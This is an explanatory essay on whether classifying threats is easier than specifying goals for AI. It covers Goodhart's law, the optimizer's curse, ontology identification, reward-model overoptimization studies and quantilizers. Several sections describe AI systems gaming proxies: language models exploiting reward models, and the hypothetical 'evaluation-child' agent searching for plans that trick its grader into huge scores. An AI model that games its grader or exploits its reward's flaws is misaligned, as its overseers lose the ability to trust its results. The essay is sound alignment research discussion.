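# Is it easier to classify threats than to specify goals? The argument that defenders need not optimize their own concepts

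## What does the argument claim?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people want. A central difficulty is specifying goals. Whoever builds a system that acts on its own has to give it a goal, and a small mistake in that goal can lead to results that nobody wanted. One proposed way around this is to build systems with a narrower job, such as reporting whether a message or a program is dangerous. This job may be easier because a system that only reports never has to search for the best or most extreme example of anything, so it may never run into the worst mistakes in its own understanding of what it is looking for.

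A goal-directed agent chooses among possible actions by how well their expected results fit an objective. An agent built to produce smiling faces, for example, predicts the results of each available action and takes the one it expects to yield the most smiling faces. A threat classifier labels inputs (messages, programs, plans, requests) as threatening or safe and takes no other action. One example is a filter for dangerous software that labels each program it receives "threat" or "safe".

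Engineers teach the agent what a smile is and the filter what makes a program dangerous in the same way. They collect examples, label them, and run a training procedure that finds a rule to separate the positive examples from the negative ones, instead of writing definitions.

### Concepts learned from examples

That rule is the system's learned concept, and it may differ from the category the engineers had in mind. *Conservative concept boundary*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, gives an example in which a person answers yes to 3, 5, 13 and 19, and no to 4, 14 and 28. "All odd numbers" fits these answers, but so do "all odd numbers between 3 and 19", "all prime numbers between 3 and 19" and a bare list of the four numbers. A procedure that prefers simple rules will tend to learn "all odd numbers", which also includes −1 and 9^999, even if the person meant one of the narrower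 rules.

In his 2008 blog post *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky considers black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side. Each has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into positive and negative. Any realistic set of labelled photos is compatible with a vast number of these sortings. He illustrates the danger of learning the wrong one with a story that he warns may never have happened. Researchers took 100 photos of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 photos of trees alone, trained a neural network on half of them, and found that it sorted the other half perfectly. In the Pentagon's own tests, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny days.

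The tank detector in the story is a threat classifier, which can make two kinds of error. A miss is a threat that it labels safe, such as a tank it takes for forest, and a false alarm is a safe input that it labels a threat. The classifier's error set is all the threats it would label safe, whether or not it ever receives them as inputs.

The smiling-faces agent goes back to a proposal that the computer scientist Bill Hibbard published in 2001. He wanted to train simple machines to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. The learned score for happy expressions would serve as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the intended goal of human happiness. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligent machine of this kind would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that by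 the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a recognizer more accurate than a human, which would certainly not classify molecular pictures as expressions of human happiness.

They disagree about what labelled examples can convey. Yudkowsky argues that the training photos include no molecular faces, so a rule that counts them as smiles fits the labels as well as a rule that does not, and the machine could learn the wrong concept. People find the right answer obvious because they already know what they want the machine to do, but the photos do not contain that knowledge. He adds that a flawless concept of the human smile would not fix the plan, since a powerful enough agent could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. This second failure comes from the difference between smiles and happiness.

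### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Goodhart's law, which takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a proxy to come apart from what it stands for once someone selects on it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms:

- Regressional: whoever selects for a high proxy score also selects for the noise in that score, so the option that comes out on top is usually less good than it looks.
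- Extremal: hard selection leads into situations unlike those in which people first observed the link between proxy and goal, and there the link may fail, much as a wind gauge may read wrongly in winds beyond its design limits.
- Causal: someone intervenes to raise the proxy, and the intervention itself breaks the link, as when a teacher changes the grades and the pupils have learned nothing more.
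- Adversarial: another agent with different goals knows the proxy and exploits or distorts it for its own ends.

These four mechanisms often occur together. In the adversarial case, the other agent can use any of the remaining three, for instance by steering selection toward extremes where the proxy is already weak.

How much damage follows depends on search pressure, meaning how strongly a process selects among options by, or against, a learned concept. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, suggest that the mechanisms appear roughly in sequence as optimization gets stronger: regressional, then causal, extremal and adversarial. They warn that a proxy can look sound under weak optimization and break down abruptly under strong optimization, with little or no sign beforehand. (The mathematics of this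 comes in the next section.)

### An AI told to make diamonds

A separate difficulty is the ontology identification problem, which is the problem of finding what a human concept refers to within a system's own description of the world. A system's ontology is the kinds of things and properties it uses in that description. A program filter's ontology might contain instructions, files and network connections, while a chemist's contains atoms and bonds.

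The standard illustration, in Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, is an AI whose goal is to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. This goal looks easy to specify because the amount of diamond seems to be just the number of carbon atoms with covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but have never heard of atomic nuclei. They give the AI a model of the world in which each atom is an entry with a type number, 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The goal is then a short piece of code that counts entries of type 6 whose list contains exactly four other entries of type 6.

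Experiments then reveal nuclear and quantum physics to the AI. A person who wanted diamonds would decide that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along. The AI's code has no step for reinterpreting its goal this way, and Arbital reports that nobody has a candidate formula for one. If the programmers have restricted the AI to hypotheses about universes made of basic atoms, the simplest remaining explanation of the experiments is that a gigantic computer, also made of basic atoms, simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the AI's camera. The AI would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe around that imaginary computer, and nobody can predict what it would do in the actual universe.

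The problem can arise because the programmers don't know what the world is ultimately made of, or because they know what a diamond is but can't find diamonds in the model the AI has learned. The inability to read the model is likely to cause trouble sooner, because a learning system will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers any new physics. Demski and Garrabrant use the term "ontological crisis" for when an agent realizes that its model, or even its goal, was expressed in a different ontology from that of the real world.

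The repair also involves a question of value. An AI that has learned about neutrons must decide whether carbon-14, which is heavier than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds, still counts, because the original definition of diamond doesn't specify this.

### The premises

With these terms the argument goes as follows.

1. Goals are hard to specify because a goal-directed agent searches for the extremes of its own learned concept.
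2. A threat classifier does no such search.
3. So its learned concept need only be right on the inputs that it meets.
4. So it avoids the ontology identification problem.

If all four hold, classifying threats is easier than specifying goals, and the absence of search is the reason.

Premise 1 can be stated formally. Let f(a) be the score that an agent's learned concept gives to the expected results of an action a. The agent returns arg max f(a), the action with the highest score. What happens therefore depends much more on whether f is accurate for that action than on whether it is accurate for ordinary ones. Taylor et al. (2016), a research agenda on aligning advanced machine learning systems, gives the example of an AI whose designers show it 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects and then ask it for a screwdriver. The designers would like a fairly average one, but the AI might make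 extremely tiny ones, which are cheaper and easier to produce and which the simplest rule for "screwdriver" may well include. The search pressure in this example is inside pressure, meaning that it comes from the system that holds the concept.

A threat classifier also computes a score f(x), but someone else supplies the x. Premise 2 is only that the classifier, in use, does not search for the input that would score highest. Its training did involve a search, but over possible rules. The odd-number rule shows the difference. Suppose the person meant the primes from 3 to 19 and the system learned "all odd numbers". A classifier with this rule, given each whole number from 1 to 20, gets 17 of the 20 right and errs only on 1, 9 and 15. An agent with the same rule, told to produce the largest instance it can, goes as far up the odd numbers as its resources allow, and every number it finds above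 19 is wrong.

Premise 3 turns the 17 out of 20 into a general claim. A classifier's error rate is the probability that it mislabels an input drawn from some distribution, and how well it does its job depends only on its error rate on the distribution it faces in use. Its error set may contain a huge number of bizarre programs that no one has written, but it may still perform well if real programs seldom fall in that set. Learning theory partly supports this. As the blog post *conservative classifiers* explains, a classifier's expected error on new inputs has guaranteed bounds when these inputs come from the same distribution as the training set, but the guarantees generally lapse when they do not. Taylor et al. draw a similar contrast with the agent. They say that the negative examples in training should be representative of those the classifier will meet later, and that a system that maximizes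 the classifier's confidence heads for edge cases that the training set often represents poorly.

The step to premise 4 is the least explicit of the four. An agent has to score every outcome it might bring about, including outcomes it can describe only with a new model of the world, so its concept of diamond must still work in the new model. A program filter receives programs in the same format as those in its training set. The argument is that if the filter labels those programs correctly, it can keep its original ontology, because it does not matter whether its internal rule for "dangerous" would match what people mean by danger in some future physics, or in kinds of programs it never receives.

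The argument has no known single original statement, and the version above is assembled from several authors' writings. Taylor et al. come closest to premises 1 to 3, but they raise the contrast to warn against using a classifier's output as a goal, not to argue for classifiers. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* criticizes the idea of limiting AI to tasks such as classification and prediction, with humans approving and carrying out every action. He argues that systems that can act will outcompete systems that cannot, partly because the ability to act, for example to choose which data to learn from, also makes them better at inference. A forum post, *Is checking that a state of the world is not dystopian*, asks whether a test for bad states of the world would be easier to specify than a good state would be to construct, but leaves the question open.

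The main counterargument to premise 3 is that people who want to get past a threat classifier partly determine which inputs it receives. An attacker who keeps trying variants of a program until one is labeled "safe" is searching for inputs the classifier gets wrong, and may find the same flaws in the concept that an agent's own search would have found.

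## Why does optimizing a learned concept break it?

According to premise 1, goals are hard to specify because an agent searches for the extremes of its own learned concept. This search leads to harm because selecting for a high score also selects for noise. The same statistical effect causes problems for companies and governments.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its name. Suppose a company compares several projects using unbiased estimates, meaning that the errors in each estimate average out to zero, and picks the project with the highest estimate. A project is more likely to be picked if its value was overestimated, so the winning estimate is too high on average even though each project's estimate is unbiased.

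In their simplest example, three options are all truly worth 0, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the average disappointment is 0.85. With four options it is 1.03, and with ten it is 1.54. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces these figures and gives a short proof for unbiased estimates of any kind. Let a be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then

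estimate(a) − worth(a) ≥ estimate(a) − worth(b) ≥ estimate(b) − worth(b).

The first step holds because b is worth at least as much as a, and the second because a has the highest estimate. The last difference averages zero because the errors do not affect which option is truly best. The first difference, the disappointment, therefore averages at least zero.

Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, though by less than the original paper reported. Its figure for three options worth −1, 0 and 1 was 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected to 0.54 after finding a mistake in their simulation. Errors that all the estimates share do less harm. If a company overestimates the oil in a field, every plan for developing that field looks better than it is, but the ranking of the plans may stay the same.

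Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what one expected beforehand and rank the options by the result. This removes the curse if the probabilities used are right, but Ben-Haim asks where one would get them. For a learned concept, one would have to know how large the concept's errors are on options unlike any that people have labelled.

An overestimated option can still be a good choice. Suppose each option has a true worth X and an error Z, both independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and the agent's learned concept gives it the score S = X + Z. These scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24, so the highest of 1,000 scores averages 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. Worth and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of any given score:

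E[X | S = s] = s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)) = s/2.

The winner's true value is therefore about 2.3, which is half its score but much better than the average of 0 for a random option. With a million options, the top score averages 6.9 and the winner's true value averages 3.4. An agent whose errors look like this should keep searching, because more search improves the expected result, even though that result is worth less than its score.

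### Errors with heavy tails

The example depends on the shape of the error distribution. A normal distribution has light tails, so extreme values are very rare. One draw in 1,000 exceeds 3.1, and one in a million exceeds 4.75. Extreme values are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution. For example, if the chance of an error exceeding z is 1/z² for any z above 1, one error in 1,000 exceeds 31, and one in a million exceeds 1,000.

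If the options have errors of this kind but their true worth is still normally distributed, the highest score almost always goes to the option with the largest error, because differences in worth are too small to outweigh it. Since the errors are independent of worth, that option is barely better than a random one. The winner among 1,000 options is worth about 0.08 on average, and the winner among a million about 0.003. Some search still helps, but the gain shrinks back toward zero as the number of options grows.

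Smaller errors only postpone the problem. If every error is a hundredth as large, the biggest among 1,000 options will be around 0.3, which hardly matters, but the biggest among 100 million will be around 100, which is enough to decide the outcome. Someone who tested this concept on a few thousand ordinary options would find it almost perfect.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, put these cases into a formal scheme. They write G for the goal and M for the proxy, which is the goal plus an error. To represent optimization, they keep only the options for which M exceeds a threshold m, and then raise m. What happens to the average of G among the remaining options, E[G | M > m], determines the case:

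- In benign Goodhart, M and G become uncorrelated among the remaining options, but the average of G still rises to its maximum.
- In weak Goodhart, the average of G stays below some level short of its maximum, however high m goes.
- In strong Goodhart, the average of G falls to its minimum.

The example with normal errors is benign. The correlation between score and worth falls from 0.71 across all options to about 0.24 among those scoring above 4.6, but worth keeps rising. The example with heavy-tailed errors shows the weak form of Goodhart's law. Majka and El-Mhamdi credit earlier papers with showing that this form occurs when error and goal are independent, the error is heavy-tailed and the goal is light-tailed. If only the goal has a heavy tail, the proxy stays informative and Goodhart's law does not apply.

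Their own contribution is to drop the assumption that an option's error is independent of its worth. When both are normally distributed and worth varies more than error, choosing options with higher scores still raises average worth, even if the two are correlated. They then construct a case in which it lowers average worth. Worth is never negative and averages 1, and the error tends to be larger when an option is worth less. With the same 1/z² errors as before, options scoring above 20 are worth only about 0.0025 on average, far less than the average of 1 from choosing at random. In this construction, errors with a lighter tail make average worth fall faster, so the outcome depends on how error relates to worth as well as on how heavy the tail is.

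The reversal rests on one constructed example. Majka and El-Mhamdi do not claim that real proxies usually behave this way, and they call for studies of how often real proxies have heavy tails. Their results still mean that premise 1 needs a qualification. Search harms the agent only when its concept has a certain kind of error, and a threat classifier trained on the same examples could have the same errors.

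### What the concept leaves out

A proxy can fail even when it contains no noise. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth analyses a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) in which the proxy measures some features of the world perfectly and omits the others. Every feature has a lowest possible value, and increasing any feature uses more of a limited resource. An agent that maximizes the proxy under these conditions drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value. To see why, suppose an omitted feature were still above its minimum. The agent could lower it a little, use the freed resource to increase a feature that the proxy counts, and raise its score, so it had not yet reached the maximum.

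Neth's example has two features, happiness x and beauty y, with a true value of x + y and a budget of 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The proxy counts only happiness. An agent that starts at (3, 3), with a true value of 6, ends at about (4.25, 0), with a true value of 4.25. If it starts at (2, 2), it ends at the same point, but the true value rises from 4 to 4.25. So optimizing a proxy that omits a feature does not always make things worse than they were.

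Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a condition under which the harm becomes arbitrarily large. Neth objects that their theorem says only what would happen if the omitted features could fall far enough, and they may not be able to. He adds that the condition excludes any case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can fail there too. He offers two conditions instead:

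- Minimal Balance: in every best achievable state, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then never reaches the best state.
- Actual Balance: some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. Maximizing the proxy then eventually does more harm than leaving things alone.

Actual Balance assumes much of what it is meant to explain, since it explicitly includes the claim that losing the feature would be worse than the present state. It is still useful because it replaces a vague worry about proxies with the definite question of whether the concept omits something people could not do without. Neth thinks it often does. A university department that counts publications can tolerate a slight drop in the significance of each paper, but no number of papers would make up for losing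 that significance entirely. His results concern only the long run and do not show how soon the harm comes.

The same reasoning explains edge instantiation, the tendency of the highest-scoring option to lie at an extreme unlike any training example. Neth quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observed that a system optimizing for only some of the variables will often push the rest to extreme values. In Taylor et al.'s example of the tiny screwdrivers, the omitted variable is size.

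An extreme option can still be the right one. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains why geometrically. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. For a small simulated world, one can list how often the agent takes each action in each situation and treat the list as a point in space. All the possible points form a solid with flat faces. Rewards are linear functions on this solid, so the true reward and the proxy the agent is trained on each have a maximum at a corner. If the two rewards point in similar directions, it may be the same corner, and hard optimization does no harm. The agent ends at a different corner if the angle between them is too large.

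One study tested how often optimizing a proxy first raises the true reward and then lowers it. It generated grids, trees and random worlds, gave each a true reward and ten proxies at varying distances from it, and optimized the proxies harder and harder. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. The worlds were tiny and the rewards random, so this figure is weak evidence of how often the same would happen to a learned concept of "good". But the result does show that optimizing an imperfect proxy hard doesn't always break it.

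### Measuring the damage in language models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI measured how the damage grows in language models. They studied reward models, neural networks that learn from people's choices between pairs of answers to score any answer. A reward model is in effect a learned concept of a good answer, and developers use it to train language models to write answers that score highly.

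Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because measuring the true quality of thousands of answers would have required many human judgements. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

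They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that it tends to produce high-scoring answers. They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the optimized system's answers have moved from the original model's. It is the logarithm of how many times more likely an answer is under the optimized system than under the original model, averaged over the optimized system's answers. For best-of-n sampling, they calculated it as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000.

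With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed

- R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and
- R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α describes how much optimization helps at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors reduce the gold score. Both values depend on the method and the proxy. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and beyond d = α/β it is lower than with no optimization. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it predicted the gold scores well.

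Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. For instance, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a proxy may learn to give longer answers higher scores without limit. In other experiments, they saw optimized models write very long answers where a short one would have been preferable. Normally distributed, independent noise could not have caused the decline, because true worth would then have kept rising with the proxy score.

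Larger proxies trained on more comparisons withstood optimization better. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. A larger language model did not exploit the proxy's errors any more than a smaller one, though the researchers compared only two sizes. The gold model was also a learned concept, so the experiment does not measure how far people's labels differ from what they want. It also did not test deliberate searches for errors. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose and warned that the curves might not apply to models that could.

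### What later work has changed

The pattern has held up with newer models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a best-of-n test in which three kinds of proxy chose among up to 405 answers from Google's Gemma models. As n grew, each proxy gave higher scores to the answers it chose. The standard reward model gave its chosen answers the highest scores of the three, but a separate gold model gave those answers the lowest.

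Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add what Gao and colleagues could not describe cleanly, the effect of the amount of training data. In their theoretical model, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed. While K is small, the gain grows as √K, which matches the early part of the 2022 curves. Once K exceeds about log M, the comparisons contain no more information to exploit, and further optimization brings no further gain. For best-of-n, K is roughly log n, so the number of answers worth searching through grows at most in proportion to the number of comparisons.

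To test the formula, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied M from 600 to 300,000. The best gold score that each proxy could reach grew about as √log M, which is very slow, since √log M increases by only 40 percent over that range. The fit was very close when the gold model's labels contained no noise and somewhat looser when they did. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted about as well. Their theory explains why gains level off, but not the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. It assumes a proxy that makes the best use of the comparisons, much as Smith and Winkler recommend, and such a proxy does not overestimate its chosen answers on average. The decline must come from proxies that fall short of this ideal.

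The KL divergence is an unreliable measure of search pressure. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same effect, and they advised against using it to compare methods. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports large differences even within one method, which rewards a model for varied answers instead of for staying close to the original model. At similar KL divergences, a 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimized severely, while a smaller and a larger one did not immediately collapse. The best-of-n formula also needs a small correction. Gao and colleagues treated log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence, but it is an upper bound, according to *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026).

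Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw a much stronger conclusion from the mathematics in their position paper, *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that strong Goodhart is plausibly the default under heavy optimization, that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a limit on how far developers optimize it. The first claim goes beyond the evidence, because Majka and El-Mhamdi needed a special construction to produce a reversal and most of the simulations by Karwowski and colleagues showed no decline at all. The second claim has more support. Gao and colleagues could predict the results of heavy search from those of lighter search, but only because they had a gold model to measure the true score. The developer of a real agent has no such model, and if they did, they could use it as the agent's goal.

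## Must a goal-directed agent put this pressure on its own concepts?

Premise 1 describes an agent that takes whichever action scores highest on its learned concept. If engineers can build useful agents that choose in some other way, a threat classifier loses its claimed advantage, because it is no longer alone in avoiding the search for the highest-scoring action. Researchers have proposed several such designs but disagree about how much of the search they remove.

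### Wanting a high grade

In 2022, the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Garrett Baker criticized a design they saw in many proposals for safe AI. One part of the system, the actor, proposes plans, and another, the grader, scores each plan by how well it fits what the designers want, such as by how many diamonds it will probably produce. The designers try to build a good grader and an actor that seeks high grades. Turner and Baker object that such an actor aims for high grades rather than diamonds, so it would choose a plan that tricks the grader into giving an enormous score over any honest plan for making diamonds.

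Their example is a mother whose child has been misbehaving at school. She could give him one of two motives. "Value-child" wants to work hard and behave well, while "evaluation-child" wants to do whatever his mother would judge to be working hard and behaving well. At first they act alike. But as evaluation-child gets smarter, he learns more about how his mother judges. She has a crush on his gym teacher, so his mental model of her gives slightly higher grades to plans that keep him near the teacher, and he works a little less. Eventually he discovers that if he writes a series of strange scribbles on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, the model returns a grade of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. Value-child has no reason to look for anything like this, because scribbling on a blackboard isn't hard work.

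Evaluation-child only looks for inputs that his model of his mother gets wrong. He never tampers with her or with the model, so protecting the grader from interference would not stop him. Turner and Baker think a much wiser grader would not stop a sufficiently capable actor either. Suppose the grade is whatever number a group of enhanced humans would write down after thinking about a plan for 5,000 years. There are so many possible plans that at least one would probably impair these people's thinking and make them write down a huge number.

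Turner and Baker also argue that simple goals are no safer, since an actor could trick a grader for petting dogs or moving a single strawberry in the same ways as a grader for human values. If so, the main problem is the search rather than the complexity of human values, much as in premise 1. Turner's personal estimate, which no experiment supports, is that there is about a 95 percent chance that nobody will train a grader able to withstand an equally intelligent actor.

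He accepts some exceptions. A grader that gives 1 to a single exact plan and 0 to everything else can't be tricked, but its designers must already know the plan. A short list of possible actions is also fairly safe. The problem arises when people want the AI to find a plan they could not have written themselves.

### Values that steer the search

Turner uses "grader-optimizer" to mean an agent whose main aim is a high grade. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun also grades plans, but Turner doesn't count him as a grader-optimizer. In a follow-up essay, Turner claims that values normally work as they do in this person. They guide the search for plans but are not its target, so they don't have to be right in every case.

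Turner describes a value as a collection of small influences on decisions, each active in certain situations. Someone who values candy might have one influence that makes getting candy a goal when they are hungry and candy is within reach, and another that makes their mouth water when they hear the word. If the second disappeared, they would still value candy. A value can even fail badly in some situations and still work in others. He imagines a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive. If the man knows this about himself, he can stay away from the house.

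This gives agents the same exemption that premise 3 gives classifiers, since the agent's concept would only have to be right in the situations it meets. Turner expects an agent to avoid its own worst errors because it can predict where a line of thought will lead. Suppose an agent that values diamonds could either improve its method of making them or study plans that involve simulating hostile superintelligences, which might persuade it of anything. It predicts that studying those plans would leave it with fewer diamonds, so it works on its method.

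Turner accepts that such agents can still make errors. One reader suggested that value-child might read some popular neuroscience, ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking, and die. Turner agreed that this could happen. He claims only that value-child would make such an error by accident, while evaluation-child searches for them. An agent that compares a few ordinary plans is still subject to the optimizer's curse, but only mildly.

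### The gap between designer and agent

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied that Turner's design still has the conflict, and seems free of it only if one forgets about the programmer. Suppose Byrnes wants diamonds, as he understands them, and tries to build an AI that wants the same thing. The AI ends up wanting diamonds as the AI understands them. Where the two concepts differ, the AI may find a new way to make diamonds that is excellent by its own concept but a loophole by his. The design with a grader has a similar gap, between his concept and the grader's.

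Rohin Shah, who also works on AI alignment, made a more general objection. An AI that achieves a great deal must act on strongly selected plans. If the basis for selecting them is slightly wrong, whether it is a grade or a value, the plans may be very bad. The mother might accidentally produce an "almost-value-child" who values difficult work, enrols in harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades. If trainers mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones and reward the AI for it, the AI may come to value pictures of diamonds. If it learns to value pretty, transparent rocks, it may one day fill the universe with quartz. These agents get exactly what they value, so they aren't fooling themselves.

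Shah added that considering only a few plans is not a safeguard in itself, since whatever process came up with those few has already done most of the selecting. He also doubted that an agent with values would stay away from the edges of its own concepts. For example, an AI with a huge number of diamond factories might discover that it can save energy by allowing some impurities. At that scale even a saving of 0.001 percent is valuable, so the AI has good reason to work out exactly how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond.

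Turner answered that this AI would want to avoid mistakes about diamonds, whereas a grader-optimizer seeks out the grader's mistakes. But the AI would judge mistakes by its own concept of diamond. It could notice that it had misapplied the concept, but it would have no internal basis for treating the concept itself as wrong if that concept differed from what people meant.

Turner sketched a program for an agent with values. It starts with an empty plan, generates five possible changes, adopts one that is predicted to produce more diamonds, and repeats this until it finds no improvement. Shah thought this looked like an ordinary search for plans that an evaluator rates highly, and he asked for a definition of grader-optimization that would exclude the program. Turner tried several and conceded that none was sufficient.

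His best answer concerned how an agent comes up with plans. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman have spent years learning about different things, so they think of different plans rather than just rating the same plans differently. Similarly, an agent rewarded for making diamonds would tend to think of plans about diamonds, and one rewarded for pleasing a grader would tend to think of plans about the grader. Shah didn't dispute this, but pointed out that safety then depends on the history of rewards, which the distinction between grades and values leaves out. He did not claim that graders are safe. He thought that neither a grader nor a set of values has to be perfect, and was unsure which would do less harm if flawed.

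Another commenter doubted that Turner's picture would still fit a more capable agent. If value-child moved to a tropical island for a year of remote lessons, his old classroom habits would no longer help him. A clever child would work out what those habits were for, adopt "working hard" as an explicit goal, and plan for it. The commenter thought that advanced AIs would do the same with all their values, and that Goodhart's law would then apply again because the explicit goals might differ from what their designers expected.

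All of this rests on thought experiments. Turner makes a good case that an agent need not look for ways to deceive itself. But premise 1 is about the gap between the agent's concept and what people meant, and Byrnes and Shah are right that sincerity doesn't help with that. A limit on how far the agent's plans stray from ordinary ones could help. Turner relies on the agent's own good sense to provide this limit, but designers can also build one in.

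### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, proposed such a limit in a 2016 paper. *New paper* (2015), MIRI's announcement of the work, gives her example of an AI whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, needs a trusted distribution. This is a list of possible actions, each with a probability, from which a random draw would be acceptably safe. It might describe what human traders do. The quantilizer ranks the actions by score and keeps the best ones until their probabilities add up to a chosen fraction q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. At q = 1 it imitates the traders. As q shrinks toward zero, it approaches a maximizer that picks the highest-scoring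 action the traders might take.

Let γ(a) be the trusted probability of an action a, and let c(a) be its true cost, which is never negative and which the score may leave out entirely. The quantilizer takes each action in the top fraction with probability γ(a)/q and never takes the others. (If an action straddles the cutoff, it gets only part of this probability.) Its expected cost is therefore at most

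Σ (γ(a)/q) · c(a) = (1/q) · Σ γ(a) · c(a),

where the sums run over all actions. The sum on the right is the expected cost of the trusted distribution, so the quantilizer multiplies that cost by at most 1/q.

With q = 1%, the factor is 100. Suppose one in a million of the traders' actions would crash the market, at a cost of $10 billion. The expected cost of imitating them is $10,000 per action. A 1% quantilizer causes a crash at most once in 10,000 actions, so its expected cost is at most $1 million per action. It reaches that maximum only if every action that would cause a crash is in the top 1%. A maximizer would cause a crash every time if the highest-scoring action were one of these.

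The bound holds for any cost, including one nobody has thought of. It requires only a distribution whose average cost is tolerable, whereas Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse also requires an estimate of the score's errors. A quantilizer can also do better than a harder search. With the heavy-tailed errors from the previous section, an option from the top 1 percent is truly worth about 0.2 on average, more than twice the value of the best-scoring of 1,000 options. With normally distributed errors, the harder search does better.

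The same arithmetic limits what a quantilizer can achieve. If one in a million of the traders' actions would bring extraordinary success, a 1% quantilizer will take such an action at most once in 10,000 tries. One critic called quantilization a failure on these grounds, arguing that a quantilizer is in effect a perfect optimizer whose strategies can be no longer than log₂(1/q) bits. For q = 1%, that is less than 7 bits, or about one typed character. This figure fairly measures how little selection takes place, but an agent that starts from the actions of skilled people may not need much selection.

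Finding a trusted distribution is harder. Turner asked what the distribution would be for a task no one has ever done, such as producing huge numbers of diamonds. Under a uniform distribution over all possible plans, many of the plans that produce enough diamonds might involve building a dangerous superintelligence. The guarantee also weakens when an agent quantilizes each step of a plan separately. If a disaster takes three particular actions in a row, a 1% quantilizer could make it 100³, or a million, times as likely as under the trusted distribution. Designers can avoid this by quantilizing over whole plans, but then they need a trusted distribution over whole plans.

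A quantilizer still ranks actions by a score. *aspiration based non maximizing ai agent designs* describes an attempt to design agents without a utility function (an overall score for outcomes). Such an agent would still need concepts to understand what people ask of it, but it would have no score to maximize.

### Choosing which cases to face

An agent can also avoid the cases in which its concept is unclear. *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a post by Flint, Shimi and Miles, asks whether an algorithm could learn a human concept from easy cases and safely extend it to cases that people can't judge. A commenter on the post objected that the concept need not cover every case. If a machine takes a diamond apart molecule by molecule and puts it back together, there may be no fact about whether the original diamond is still there. The system can answer "ambiguous" and choose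 a plan that leaves the diamond in its vault. Likewise, an agent that must make sure nobody is burning in a volcano only has to bring about a situation in which clearly no one is there, without deciding which arrangements of molecules count as a person.

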